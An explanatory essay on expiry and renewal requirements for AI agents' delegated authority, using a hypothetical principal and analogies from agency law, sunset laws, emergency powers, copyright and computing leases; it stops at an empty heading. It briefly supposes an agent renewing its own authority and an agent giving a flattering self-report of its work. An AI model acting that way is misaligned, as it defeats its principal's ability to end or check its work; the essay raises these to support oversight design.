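# Sunset, renewal and reconfirmation requirements for delegated AI authority

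## Why an AI agent's authority can outlast the person who gave it

AI agents are software systems that can plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement (Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). They can now shop, book travel, answer messages and move money on a person's behalf. An agent needs authority from that person and working access to their accounts. Both usually last until someone revokes them, so the agent carries on if the person dies, becomes too ill to supervise it, or stops paying attention. One remedy is a renewal requirement, under which the agent's authority ends on a set date unless a living person extends it.

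Suppose Elena, who is 71, has an AI agent that manages €2 million for her, pays her disabled brother's rent, and administers her pledge to fund a research project for twenty years. If she made the pledge this year, she will be 91 when it ends. She set no end date for the agent's authority over any of these tasks.

Elena is the *principal*, the person or organisation an agent acts for. She has given the agent a *mandate*: a purpose, certain powers, limits on those powers, and a duration. It is a *standing mandate* because it covers continuing work rather than a single task. The agent also holds *access credentials*, the digital keys and tokens that let it into her bank account and her email. These credentials can easily allow things the mandate does not. Bucci and Lu warn in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that without explicit controls, a system acts up to the limit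 of what it can do, regardless of what its principal has permitted. The report is a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity.

*Revocation* is a deliberate act that ends a mandate early. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the right of account holders to use AI agents, makes revocability part of the definition of delegation, because an authorisation that the user cannot withdraw starts to resemble a transfer of the account. A mandate with an end date runs for a *term*. *Renewal* is a fresh act by an authorised living person that extends the mandate for another term. If nobody renews it in time, the mandate *lapses*. A mandate is *stale* when it is still in force although its principal is dead or incapable, or no longer wants it.

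### What the common law does when a principal dies

Under the common law of agency, which governs people who act for others, an agent's authority ends when the principal dies. Agency rests on consent and control. The principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and under her direction, and the agent accepts. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote an official comment that control requires the principal to be able, throughout the relationship, to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and revoke the authority. A dead principal can do none of these things, so she no longer has the control that agency requires.

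Courts used to apply strictly the rule that a principal's death ends the agent's authority. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, Hartwig held a power of attorney from Weber and used it in a dealing with Bridgman after Weber had died. The court held the act void even though Bridgman did not know of the death. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* quotes the older American restatement of the rule, which says that death "terminates the authority of the agent without notice to him", with some exceptions.

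The modern version is gentler, and the difference matters for software. Section 3.07(2) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, keeps the principle that an individual principal's death terminates the agent's actual authority. But the termination takes effect only when the agent has notice of the death. Against a third party who deals with the agent, it takes effect when that third party has notice. A human steward who sells some of Elena's shares the morning after her death, before anyone has telephoned, still acts with authority. Some statutes go the same way. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, acts in good faith under a durable power of attorney, by someone without actual knowledge of the death, bind the principal's successors. (Elena, with her savings in euros, probably lives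 under a civil code with defaults of its own. The American rule is useful here because it sets out the role of notice so plainly.)

The law has also long accepted that some powers should survive the person who gave them. Under *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1823, a power of attorney generally ends when the person who gave it dies. The exception is a power "coupled with an interest", which requires the holder to have an interest in the thing itself, beyond the right to carry out the power. An ordinary steward has no such interest, and neither does a program.

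It is doubtful that any of this applies directly to an AI agent, so the death rule applies to Elena's agent only by analogy. Kolt quotes the Restatement's comment that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent at common law, and that programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kolt reads "at present" as leaving room for a different rule later, and cites scholars on both sides. A commentary in the JOLT Digest applies the instrumentality view to software that enters websites for a user. On that view, the program has the user's own right of access, limited to the task she delegated.

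If the analogy with a human steward holds, the modern rule would end an AI agent's authority only when the agent has notice of the principal's death. A human steward hears of a death in the course of ordinary life, when a relative calls or the office closes for the funeral. People don't think to inform a program, and it is unclear what would count as informing it, or whether an undertaker's invoice in an inbox the agent reads would be enough. Until something counts as notice, the agent would keep its authority in law as well as in practice.

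An agent's authority also does not expire with time by default. Under Ohio's statute on the *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*, an agent can still exercise that authority "notwithstanding a lapse of time" since the principal signed, unless the document provides otherwise.

### Why a key keeps working

When Elena's agent orders a payment, the bank's server checks that the agent's access credential has a genuine signature, has not expired, and covers that kind of payment. Elena's death does not change the result of any of these checks, so the payment still goes through.

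The extreme case is an agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single operator can switch off. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine such an agent earning its own income and paying for its own computing. No key expires when the owner dies, and no rule of the network distinguishes "a wallet whose owner is dead from one whose owner is asleep". *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) also treats the principal's death as a fact that the chain can never compute. Both papers are speculative design and invent inheritance schemes, but their technical premise holds outside the fiction because a signature made with a valid key is valid regardless of who, if anyone, is behind it.

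In Elena's more ordinary case, her bank may well freeze the account once a relative sends in a death certificate. But that still depends on a person knowing which accounts exist and taking action.

An agent that reads Elena's mail will come across the letters of condolence, and a modern language model can infer from them that she has died. Bucci and Lu therefore overgeneralize when they write that automated systems only follow their rules and parameters and do not replicate a human delegate's judgement about the limits of a mandate. But the agent would have to infer her death correctly and then stop without being told to, because the bank's server would still accept its credentials.

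### Three ways for a mandate to go stale

The Montana Code Annotated (2023), under the heading *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest*, lists the principal's death, the principal's incapacity to contract, and revocation. An AI agent's mandate goes stale through the same events, with one important change.

Death is the cleanest of them. It happens at a moment, it is permanent, and an official record usually follows. The difficulty lies entirely in getting the fact from the record to the systems on which the agent acts. (An organisation can die too. Hu and Fangting mention the online collective that dissolves into apathy, for which no one issues a certificate.)

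Loss of capacity is harder, because it often has no date. Elena may manage her affairs well on Monday and badly on Thursday. Under the American Law Institute's section 3.08, her loss of capacity to do an act ends the agent's authority to do it only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her incapable. She may also state in writing that the authority continues regardless, which is how a durable power of attorney works. The agent's work therefore should not always stop when the principal loses capacity, but she can no longer correct it. The problem is hardly rare. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* notes that more than 55 million people in the United States, and more than 700 million worldwide, are over 65.

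A principal may also be alive but have changed her mind or forgotten the mandate. The Montana list needs its change for this case, because revocation ends a mandate, but a change of mind that never becomes a revocation leaves it in force. Suppose Elena loses faith in the research project in its sixth year and means to act but doesn't, or no longer remembers that the agent pays the instalments. A human steward would have some duty to notice. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent reasonably to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Applying that standard takes tact and some knowledge of Elena, which a token does not provide.

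### Authority that was good when someone checked it

The Foundation's draft, which Debbie Bucci edited, traces these cases to one flaw. It applies to delegation the idea of a programming error called time-of-check to time-of-use, in which a program checks a condition but acts on it after the condition has changed. Some system checks Elena's authority when she sets the agent up or when a session begins. The agent uses that authority months later, and no one checks in between whether the reasons for it still hold. This can happen without a hacker or a malfunction, and the draft describes it as "the valid request made for an invalid reason".

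On paper, the common law never had this gap. Under the Restatement, an agent's actual authority depends on the circumstances "at the time of taking action", and an individual principal's capacity is assessed at that time too. Human agents make this later check informally, in their own heads, but software systems check only at the start.

The draft uses "ghost execution" for one specific form of this problem, in which valid credentials keep authorising actions after the purpose behind them has ended. This can happen while the principal is alive and well. Suppose the research project closes in its ninth year. Elena's agent learns of this and marks the pledge as finished. But it had earlier handed the job of sending the instalments to another agent (*sub-delegation*), and that agent never learns that the project has closed. Its token is still valid and the policy check passes, so the money leaves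 the account.

Short-lived tokens do not solve this problem, because many systems let the software fetch a new token when the old one expires, with no person involved. Each refresh extends the agent's access without confirming that anyone still wants the work done. The Decentralized Identity Foundation therefore distinguishes the lifetime of a credential from the lifetime of the mission it serves.

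The draft's remedy is to check authority at the moment of each action and to refuse the action unless that authority is positively confirmed. The check would include whether the principal can still stand behind the agent, which the draft proposes to represent on a scale of five states. It acknowledges that no current authorisation framework specifies such a signal. The draft argues from how authorisation systems work and gives no figures for how often stale authority does damage. Its account of the mechanism is convincing because every step is ordinary token behaviour.

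### Who has to act

To revoke an agent's authority, someone must know that the agent exists, want it to stop, have the power to stop it, and be well enough to use that power. Elena meets all of these conditions today. After her death she will meet none, and her relatives may not know that the agent exists. The Foundation's draft similarly argues that revocation works well for discrete, institutional changes, such as when an employee leaves and the company closes the account, but badly for a gradual change in a person who cannot start the revocation herself.

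An AI agent's mandate with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. If the person who granted it dies or becomes incapacitated, it lapses at the end of its term without anyone having to provide a death certificate or medical opinion, or find a relative with the right password. Expiry also limits the damage an outdated mandate can do. If the person dies three months into a one-year term, the mandate can outlast them by nine months at most, whereas a mandate without a term could continue indefinitely.

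Software can enforce an expiry date on an agent's authority more strictly than the law can enforce the agent's duties. Desai and Riedl argue that software engineering can constrain an AI agent in ways arguably stronger than the penalties that discipline a human agent, and Kolt doubts that penalties would work on AI agents at all. Both arguments favour a limit that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, but the systems on which the agent acts must enforce that limit. If Elena's mandate lapses and the bank still honours the agent's token, the agent can keep withdrawing money, and her estate is left with a legal argument for recovering it.

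Authority that expires must still be revocable. If a thief steals the agent's token in the second week of a one-year term, nobody should wait for the term to end. Expiry also does not meet what the Foundation regards as the real requirement, that authority end when its justification ends, because a mandate can lose its purpose the day after Elena renews it. The draft treats a finite duration as a practical control that limits the time available for misuse.

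The larger difficulty is that an expiry date, like the blockchain, works the same way whether the owner is dead or only inactive, but its error is to end authority that a living owner still wants to give. Elena may be in hospital with a broken hip the week her mandate is due for renewal. It then lapses although she wanted to keep it, an *unwanted lapse*, and her brother's rent goes unpaid. Even if she has died, her brother is probably better off for the first few months if the outdated mandate keeps paying his rent than if it lapses.

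## What sunset laws, licence renewals and time-limited trusts have achieved

For centuries, lawmakers have put end dates on authority. Experience with three legal models gives designers some idea of how often an end date removes something outdated, and how often it removes something people still wanted. Under a sunset law, a public body or power ends on a set date unless a legislature votes to keep it. A licence or registered right runs out unless its holder applies for more time. A time-limited trust lets an owner control property into the future, up to a limit that nobody can extend. The models differ most in the *renewer*, the person entitled to renew, and this explains much of the difference in their results.

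### Armies that need a fresh vote

The US Constitution lets Congress raise armies, but Article I, section 8 bars it from funding them for more than two years at a time. The navy has no such limit. Critics feared that a government with a permanent army would turn it on the public. Alexander Hamilton answered in *Federalist 26*, an essay written to win support for the Constitution, that Congress would have to debate at least once every two years whether to keep an army at all, and to decide "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". The House of Representatives is elected every two years, so each new House has to make the decision for itself.

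Hamilton had British practice in mind. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it unlawful for the Crown to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. In the same year Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act, which allowed courts martial to punish mutiny and desertion but lasted only a few months. Without the act, the army could not punish deserters under military law in peacetime. Parliament passed a new act almost every year until 1879 and has kept the principle of regular renewal since. It now passes a full armed forces act every five years, and in the years between, both Houses must approve an order to keep the law in force.

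Neither legislature has abolished its army this way, and Hamilton did not expect Congress to. The limit was meant to force a public decision and to leave control of the money with people who did not command the troops.

The money did run out once, in 1877, when the two houses of Congress could not agree on the use of soldiers in the South and adjourned without an army appropriation. Soldiers went unpaid from July until November, but the army kept working and fought a war against the Nez Perce in those months. The lapse was unwanted, since both houses wanted an army, and it harmed soldiers who had no part in the quarrel. Elena's brother would be in much the same position if her agent's mandate lapsed over a dispute about her investments.

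### State agencies with an abolition date

In the 1970s American states applied the idea to ordinary government. Colorado, Florida and Alabama passed sunset laws in 1976. All fifty state legislatures considered one between 1976 and 1982, and 36 eventually passed broad versions. Supporters hoped that agencies which had outlived their purpose would be abolished unless somebody could make a case for keeping them.

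Texas, which joined in 1977, has kept the most thorough system. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has twelve members, ten of them legislators. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the procedure. State law gives each agency a date on which it ends unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. Before that date the agency writes an evaluation of itself. The commission's staff then make their own investigation, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report. The commission holds a hearing and votes on what to recommend, and the Legislature decides. If it lets the agency go, the agency may carry on business for up to a year. (That year is a *wind-down*: the limited powers and steps that apply after a lapse, to close or hand over the business.)

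The staff first ask whether the state still needs the agency. They also ask whether it performs duties that no statute authorises, and whether those duties are necessary. Someone reviewing an AI agent after a year of unsupervised work could ask the same questions. The confidential comments also matter, because they mean the agency's account of itself is never the only evidence. An AI agent could easily write Elena a fluent summary of its year, so she would need another source to check it against, such as her bank statements or a conversation with the research project.

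Outright abolition is uncommon. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that, by 2025, Texas had conducted 603 reviews and abolished 42 agencies outright and another 54 with some of their functions moved elsewhere. About 7 percent of reviews have therefore ended in outright abolition, though this figure is rough because many agencies have had several reviews and some are exempt from abolition. The first round was harsher. In 1978 the commission reviewed 26 agencies and recommended abolishing seven. First reviews probably remove the most obviously unnecessary agencies, leaving fewer for later reviews to find.

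The reviews change far more agencies than they abolish. The Sunset Advisory Commission reports that 80 percent of its recommendations to the Legislature since 2001 have become law. It also claims $17 in savings and extra revenue for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985, though it has an interest in reporting a high return.

One agency, the Texas Lottery Commission, did lapse in 2025. The sunset commission had found that it often played a passive role in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. The Legislature declined to pass a bill to continue the agency, but passed a separate act that moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department and ordered a limited review of the lottery for 2028–29. Ticket sales continued, and the lapse did no damage because legislators had chosen it and arranged a successor.

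In 2009 the Texas legislature's session ended before it had continued several state agencies, including the Department of Transportation, the largest in the state. No one had decided to abolish the department, but the governor had to call a special session to save it.

Such a deadline also gives power to anyone who can hold up the renewal. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used the approaching expiry of the Texas Medical Board and several other agencies to force a special session on unrelated bills. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that because a sunset bill must pass, special interests load it with measures that enlarge government, when the process was supposed to make government more efficient. The foundation would repeal the "must pass" provision and have the commission concentrate on abolishing things.

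By 1992, only 22 of the 36 states with sunset systems still used them. Reviews took up much of legislators' time, the professions under review lobbied hard, and few sizeable agencies closed. A legislature that expected to shrink the government had reason to be disappointed, but one that wanted better-run agencies might have found the reviews worthwhile if it could fund them. Texas employs permanent staff to carry out its reviews, and the current round runs from September 2025 to January 2027.

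An end date can also make the original grant too easy to obtain. Under the US Senate's budget rules, a tax cut that would add to the deficit beyond the period of the budget plan needs 60 votes out of 100, but one that expires in time can pass with a simple majority. Supporters of the 2001 tax cuts lacked the 60 votes, so they made the cuts expire at the end of 2010. Congress extended the cuts when the date came and later made most of them permanent. Elena may likewise give her agent wider powers than she otherwise would because the grant is "only for a year", and then renew them because so much depends on them by then.

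### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

In all these cases the body that granted the authority also decides whether to extend it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president, who holds the emergency powers, makes that decision.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after finding that old emergency declarations were still in force. *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, Goitein's 2024 testimony to the US Senate, recounts how Senator Charles Mathias discovered in the early 1970s that a state of emergency from 1950, the first year of the Korean War, had never ended and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. A special Senate committee found four such emergencies, which together gave the president hundreds of extra powers. *National Emergencies*, a briefing from the Conference Board, a business research group, puts the number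 of powers on the committee's list at 470.

Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president who declares a national emergency gains access to powers in more than 130 statutory provisions. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could originally end an emergency at any time by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. The act also required Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not make binding decisions without presenting them to the president. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) points out that Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In practice, the remaining limit is the one-year term, which the president can renew.

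The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list from a law institute at New York University, listed 91 declarations as of June 2026. According to its status entries, 47 were clearly in force and as many as 54 may have been. Of the 47, 24 were more than ten years old, and the oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Congress has ended one emergency by resolution, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023.

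The renewals can be very brief. In September 2026 President Trump extended the emergency that George W. Bush had declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The official notice gave the reason that "the terrorist threat continues" (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Diamond notes that when Trump extended the national energy emergency in January 2026, he gave no additional explanation. This is *reconfirmation*, a light form of renewal in which the person says only that the arrangement should continue, which takes a minute whether or not the emergency is real.

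Presidents do not need Congress's approval to keep these emergencies in force, though their long duration does not prove abuse. Most of them support economic sanctions, many against hostile governments, and Congress might well approve a good number if a president had to ask.

The yearly term has still helped to end some emergencies that might otherwise have been forgotten. Five emergencies on the Brennan Center list seem to have ended only because no president continued them. One was the emergency for the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which nobody revoked. Under the rules before 1976, it could still be in force. It was the kind of authority that Mathias found, and it expired without anyone having to remember that it existed.

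A lapse costs a president little, though, because the president can simply declare the emergency again. One of the five was a 2020 emergency over the security of the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the electricity network. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026), a fact sheet from August, announces a new one on the same subject. Sometimes a lapse has no visible effect. An emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018, according to the Brennan Center, because one extension came early and the next came more than a year after it. Presidents have gone on extending that emergency ever since. An expired power, like a lapsed mandate at Elena's bank, stops only when somebody refuses to honour it. (Some surveillance laws let existing investigations continue after the expiry date, which is a different problem.)

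Goitein would move the decision to renew an emergency declaration from the president to Congress. A declaration would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and each later renewal would also need Congress's approval. *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026), published by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, reports that committees in both houses approved bills to this effect in December 2024 with only one vote against, but that nobody had reintroduced the main bill by May 2026.

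The parallel with an AI agent is fairly direct, since Elena, like Congress, granted the powers and needs protection from their misuse. If her agent can renew its own authority, or persuade another system to do so, her yearly term works like one the president can renew. It would still end the authority of an agent that people had forgotten and no software was renewing, but not that of an agent still at work.

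### Why broadcasters renew and most authors did not

Licences put the burden of applying on the holder, and the results run to both extremes.

An American radio or television station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), usually for eight years. Under rules Congress wrote in 1996, the FCC must grant a station's renewal application if the station has served the public interest and has committed no serious violations or pattern of abuse. The FCC may not consider rival applicants until it has decided to refuse the renewal, and the old licence stays in force while the application is pending.

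The FCC almost always renews broadcast licences. One famous exception is WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, which lost its licence in 1969 after Black residents and the United Church of Christ had fought for years over its racist programming. Even then, the FCC had wanted to renew the licence, but a federal appeals court overruled it. In 1981 the FCC cut the renewal form for most stations to roughly the size of a postcard.

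Most American copyrights lapsed when holders had to renew them. For works published before 1978, copyright lasted 28 years, and the holder could obtain a second term by registering a renewal during the twenty-eighth year. The fee was a few dollars for most of that time. William Landes and Richard Posner's *Indefinitely Renewable Copyright* (2003) found that holders renewed fewer than 11 percent of the copyrights registered between 1883 and 1964. Barbara Ringer's 1960 study for the US Copyright Office found that owners renewed roughly three quarters of films but about 7 percent of books.

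Broadcasters and authors differ in how much they stand to gain from filing a renewal form. A station's whole business depends on its licence, and it employs lawyers who know the renewal date. Viewers who might object would each gain very little from a long legal fight, so most never start one. The owner of the copyright in a 28-year-old technical manual, by contrast, would have to remember the date and send in the form and the fee for a right that would probably earn nothing. Film studios had valuable catalogues and staff to manage them, so they mostly renewed their copyrights.

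Landes and Posner took the low renewal rate as evidence that most copyrights lose nearly all their commercial value within 28 years. This is surely right for most of them. A low rate can therefore be a success, because renewal keeps the rights that somebody values and releases the rest to the public without an official having to judge which is which.

Renewal requirements can also end rights that owners meant to keep. The owner of the 1946 film *It's a Wonderful Life* failed to renew its copyright in 1974, apparently through a clerical error. Television stations could then show the film without paying for the copyright in it, and they showed it so often that it became a Christmas institution. When Congress replaced the renewal system in 1976, a House committee complained of the "inadvertent and unjust loss of copyright" it had caused. New works received a single long term, and in 1992 Congress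 made renewal automatic for the works from 1964 to 1977 that were still in their first term. This ended the unwanted lapses, but it also meant that owners no longer had to show that they still cared about a work.

Neither pattern fits Elena exactly, because she has to do the renewing while her brother gets the rent and the research project gets the pledge. If renewal is a nuisance, she may let a mandate lapse that matters a great deal to him but only a little to her daily life. The company that supplies the agent presumably earns fees for as long as the agent runs, so it would happily file the renewal form for her. A designer who allows this should expect renewal rates about as high as those for television station licences.

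### Trusts that nobody can extend

In a trust, an owner transfers property to a trustee, who must manage it for beneficiaries on terms the owner has written. Those terms can bind the trustee long after the owner's death. English courts worried about this from the seventeenth century onward, and the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* of 1682 began the line of decisions that became the rule against perpetuities.

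The rule against perpetuities limits how far into the future an owner can leave ownership undecided. An interest in property "vests" when it is certain who is entitled to it and no condition remains to be met. Under the traditional rule, an interest is void unless it must vest, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the owner created it (a "life in being").

Suppose Elena dies on 1 June 2030 in a country that applies the traditional rule. Her will places her €2 million in trust. Her brother receives the income for life, and after his death the fund goes to any of his children who reach 25. He is 68 and has one daughter, who is 24.

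Time runs from 1 June 2030, when the will takes effect and the brother and his daughter are both lives in being. A court then asks whether the gift to the children could possibly vest too late, however unlikely the events. The brother might have a son in 2031, since the old rule treats a person of any age as capable of having children. The brother and his daughter might then both die in 2032. The limit would fall 21 years later, in 2053, but the son would not turn 25 until 2056. Because this could happen, the gift to the children is void from the first day, and the daughter loses it too, although she would have turned 25 within the year. If Elena had written 21 instead of 25, the gift would have been valid, because any child of her brother's must reach 21 within 21 years of his death, plus the remaining months of pregnancy if the child is born after he dies.

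Lawyers often got the rule against perpetuities wrong. In *Lucas v. Hamm* (1961), the Supreme Court of California held that a lawyer who had drafted a will in breach of the rule was not negligent, because the subject was so difficult. Well-advised people could extend the period by naming as the trust's lives in being all of a monarch's descendants alive on the date of the gift. At least one of them was almost certain to reach a great age, and the trust could run until 21 years after the last of them died.

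Lawmakers have since simplified the rule or removed it. England and Wales moved in 2010 to a fixed period of 125 years for new trusts, partly because the lives were hard to trace. Florida allows 1,000 years, which is in practice no limit. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and Ireland did so in 2009. Many American states followed South Dakota to compete for trustees' fees, rather than for the value a very long trust can have as a commitment. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach, in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), estimated that about $100 billion in trust assets had moved to the states that abolished the rule.

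The rule against perpetuities sets a deadline for settling who owns the property, and the trust can continue for a while after that. In English law, however, once all the beneficiaries are adults of sound mind and their rights are settled, they can together end the trust and take the property, even if the dead owner wanted it to continue.

Nobody can extend a time-limited trust when it reaches its limit, however well it has worked. This makes sense because the limit is meant to stop the dead from governing the living indefinitely. The owner can no longer reconsider, and the trustee should not decide on an extension because they are paid for as long as the trust lasts. The same reasoning suggests that an AI agent's mandate should have a final date that no renewal can move. If Elena's successors wanted the agent to continue after that date, they could give it a new mandate of their own.

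### Whether the review or the lapse does the good

Texas gives the best reason to think that the review matters more than the lapse. Most reviews there end with the agency continuing in a different form. When the commission's staff examined the state's alcohol regulator in 2018–19, they found it enforcing laws that had barely changed since 1935. Nobody proposed to stop regulating alcohol, so a yes-or-no vote on the regulator's existence would not have addressed the outdated laws. After the review, the Legislature cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36.

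However, a legislature can ignore a duty to review if neglecting it has no consequence. The National Emergencies Act required Congress to meet every six months to consider whether each emergency should end, but it set no penalty for failing to do so, and Congress largely ignored the duty for some four decades. In Texas, an agency is abolished if legislators ignore its sunset date, and the Sunset Advisory Commission describes that date as a "strong incentive to closely examine" an agency's work. On this view, the lapse is useful mainly as a threat that a good system rarely has to carry out.

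There is some evidence that the threat of abolition is not essential to sunset review. Nine of the twelve bodies that Texas reviewed in 2024–25 were not subject to abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission, and the Legislature still adopted 76 percent of the commission's funding and statutory recommendations for that round. That figure combines the nine with the other three, so it doesn't settle the question. At most, it suggests that a paid staff and a fixed calendar might achieve part of what a deadline achieves elsewhere.

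Elena has no staff, so she will probably need the deadline to make her sit down and look.

Elena's three tasks call for different models. The investment mandate suits a sunset with a real review, in which she can renew the mandate, end it, narrow the agent's powers or change its instructions. The rent needs more protection against an accidental lapse, since her brother would suffer if she forgot to renew the agent's authority. The Texas practice of a year's grace is closer to what he needs than the copyright system, in which a single missed form could end protection. The pledge ends in its twentieth year, and the agent's authority to pay it can end permanently then, as a time-limited trust's would. If Elena is alive at 91 and wants to fund something else, she can give a new mandate.

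## Choosing what should expire

Anyone setting an end date has to choose what it ends. Elena could put one on the access credential that her agent shows the bank, which typically lasts minutes or hours. She could put one on a single task, such as paying the October rent, or on the standing mandate that authorizes it, which lasts months or years. Or she could put one on the agent's entire operation, including any work it has already started on other people's computers. The choice matters because ending one of these often leaves the others active.

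### What stops and what keeps going

After an agent's access credential expires, the bank refuses new requests that use it. The agent keeps running, may hold other credentials, and can usually ask for a replacement. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Stopping that request takes the cooperation of the service carrying it out. Expiry has the same limit. If the bank accepts a transfer order from Elena's agent at 11:59 and the agent's token expires at noon, the bank still completes the transfer.

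Suppose the agent used its token once, in January, to set up a standing order for monthly payments to her brother's landlord. The bank now pays the rent automatically without checking the token again, so the payments continue even after all the agent's credentials expire.

A credential can also expire too soon, for instance after the agent has sold some shares but before it has moved the proceeds. Refreshing tokens automatically prevents such interruptions.

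Authority for a single task ends when the task does, so once the agent has paid the October rent, nobody can use that authority to pay it again. But on 1 November the agent starts a new task under the same mandate, so nobody asks Elena whether she still wants the rent paid, however short the tasks are.

A deadline on a task may not stop the task. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines two common standards: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Both treat cancellation as a request that the receiving system tries to carry out. An acknowledgement shows that the system received the request, but the underlying work may continue.

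When a standing mandate lapses, the agent loses permission for a whole line of work. It may no longer start next month's rent payment or next week's share purchase. The mandate also records the decision Elena made, so it is the natural place to ask her to decide again. But the bank checks only tokens, so somebody has to connect those tokens to the mandate.

That connection causes problems when one credential serves several mandates. Suppose a single bank token covers both Elena's investments and her brother's rent, and the investment mandate lapses. If the bank cancels the token, the rent goes unpaid, but if it keeps the token active for the rent, the agent can go on moving investment money. Zhu and Wang analyse the same problem in a remote worker program that two authorisations support. In their solution, the program may continue only after the system has moved it, in one indivisible step,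 onto the authorisation that is still in force. For Elena, this would mean swapping the old token for one that can pay only the landlord. It would be simpler to give each mandate its own token from the start.

Ending an agent's whole operation is much harder than switching the agent off. Zhu and Wang list what can remain after an agent's program stops: tasks on other machines, messages in queues, scheduled jobs, reservations, and credentials that the agent has passed on. In their central example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The person in charge then successfully cancels the task and revokes the token, and sees the program exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a program elsewhere can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

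Their protocol for a real shutdown begins by retiring the authorisation in a central record, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each service that could still act then puts up a "fence" and refuses anything that depends on the retired authorisation. Finally, the system accounts for every message that was in transit between services, since two services can both report that they have nothing left to do while a message is still travelling between them. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service doesn't answer, the result is indeterminate, no matter how long the wait.

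Zhu and Wang ran the protocol through 17 test cases with no real outside providers. Two runs that only cancelled the task let an already scheduled action go through, as did one that only retired the authorisation. Two runs that also put up the fences blocked it. The tests are small and Zhu and Wang designed them themselves, but they show that it is not enough to stop issuing new authority while earlier work is still pending. The protocol cannot undo anything that a service accepted before its fence went up. It also cannot certify a service that offers no way to check or block pending work, and many banks and shops may well be in that position.

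A full shutdown is therefore the most thorough kind of expiry, but for Elena it is also the least selective. With a single end date for everything, forgetting about her investments would also stop her rent payments, and no agent would be left to tell the research project what had happened. She would do better to give each mandate its own end date and have the credentials and tasks under it end no later than that.

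### Leases in distributed computing

Rights that expire on their own are an old idea in computing. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, used them to solve a problem with shared files. Workstations on a network kept local copies of files because fetching them from a central server every time was slow, but the copies became out of date if somebody changed the original.

Earlier systems had mostly chosen one of two extremes. Some made the workstation check with the server every time it opened a file, which loaded the server heavily. Others let the workstation keep using its copy indefinitely unless the server notified it of a change. The later version of the Andrew file system worked roughly this way. If its server could not reach a workstation, it allowed the change anyway, and the workstation might keep using the old copy. Elena's agent is in a similar position if its authority lasts until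 revoked, because the revocation message may never arrive.

Under Gray and Cheriton's definition, a lease gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". Suppose a workstation fetches a program file with a ten-second lease. It can reuse its copy during those ten seconds without checking with the server, but must check after that. If someone wants to install a new version before the lease expires, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one doesn't respond, the server waits for that lease to expire and then installs the new version.

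The delay is at most ten seconds whether the workstation crashed or someone unplugged a cable, so nobody has to find out why it stopped responding. Making an AI agent's authority expire is appealing for the same reason.

The holder of a lease has to keep renewing it, and Gray and Cheriton give a simple formula for the traffic this creates. If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and a lease lasts *t* seconds, each request to the server covers about 1 + *Rt* reads, so the renewal traffic is 1/(1 + *Rt*) of what it would be if the workstation checked every time. In the system they measured, *R* was 0.864, so a ten-second lease gives 1/(1 + 8.64), or about a tenth of the traffic. The total load on the server was then within 5 percent of what it would be with leases that never expired. Nearly all the reduction came from the first few seconds, so a longer lease would have added risk for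 very little gain. A person can't renew a mandate every ten seconds, but choosing how long it lasts involves the same trade-off between the work of renewal and the risk of a longer term.

Leases also need reliable clocks. A workstation whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired by the server's clock. If Elena's mandate ends at midnight, the bank should use its own clock, rather than the agent's, to check whether the mandate has expired.

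A file lease in Gray and Cheriton's system protects against the holder of a right going silent, whereas an agent's mandate needs protection against the disappearance of the person who granted it. Elena's agent will keep running as long as it has power. If it could extend its own lease, the renewals would not show whether the person who granted the mandate was still there. Gray and Cheriton noticed a mild form of this problem. When workstations renew their leases in advance, an idle one keeps renewing leases for files that nobody is using, so its renewals show only that it is still switched on.

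### Who has to act at the end of the term

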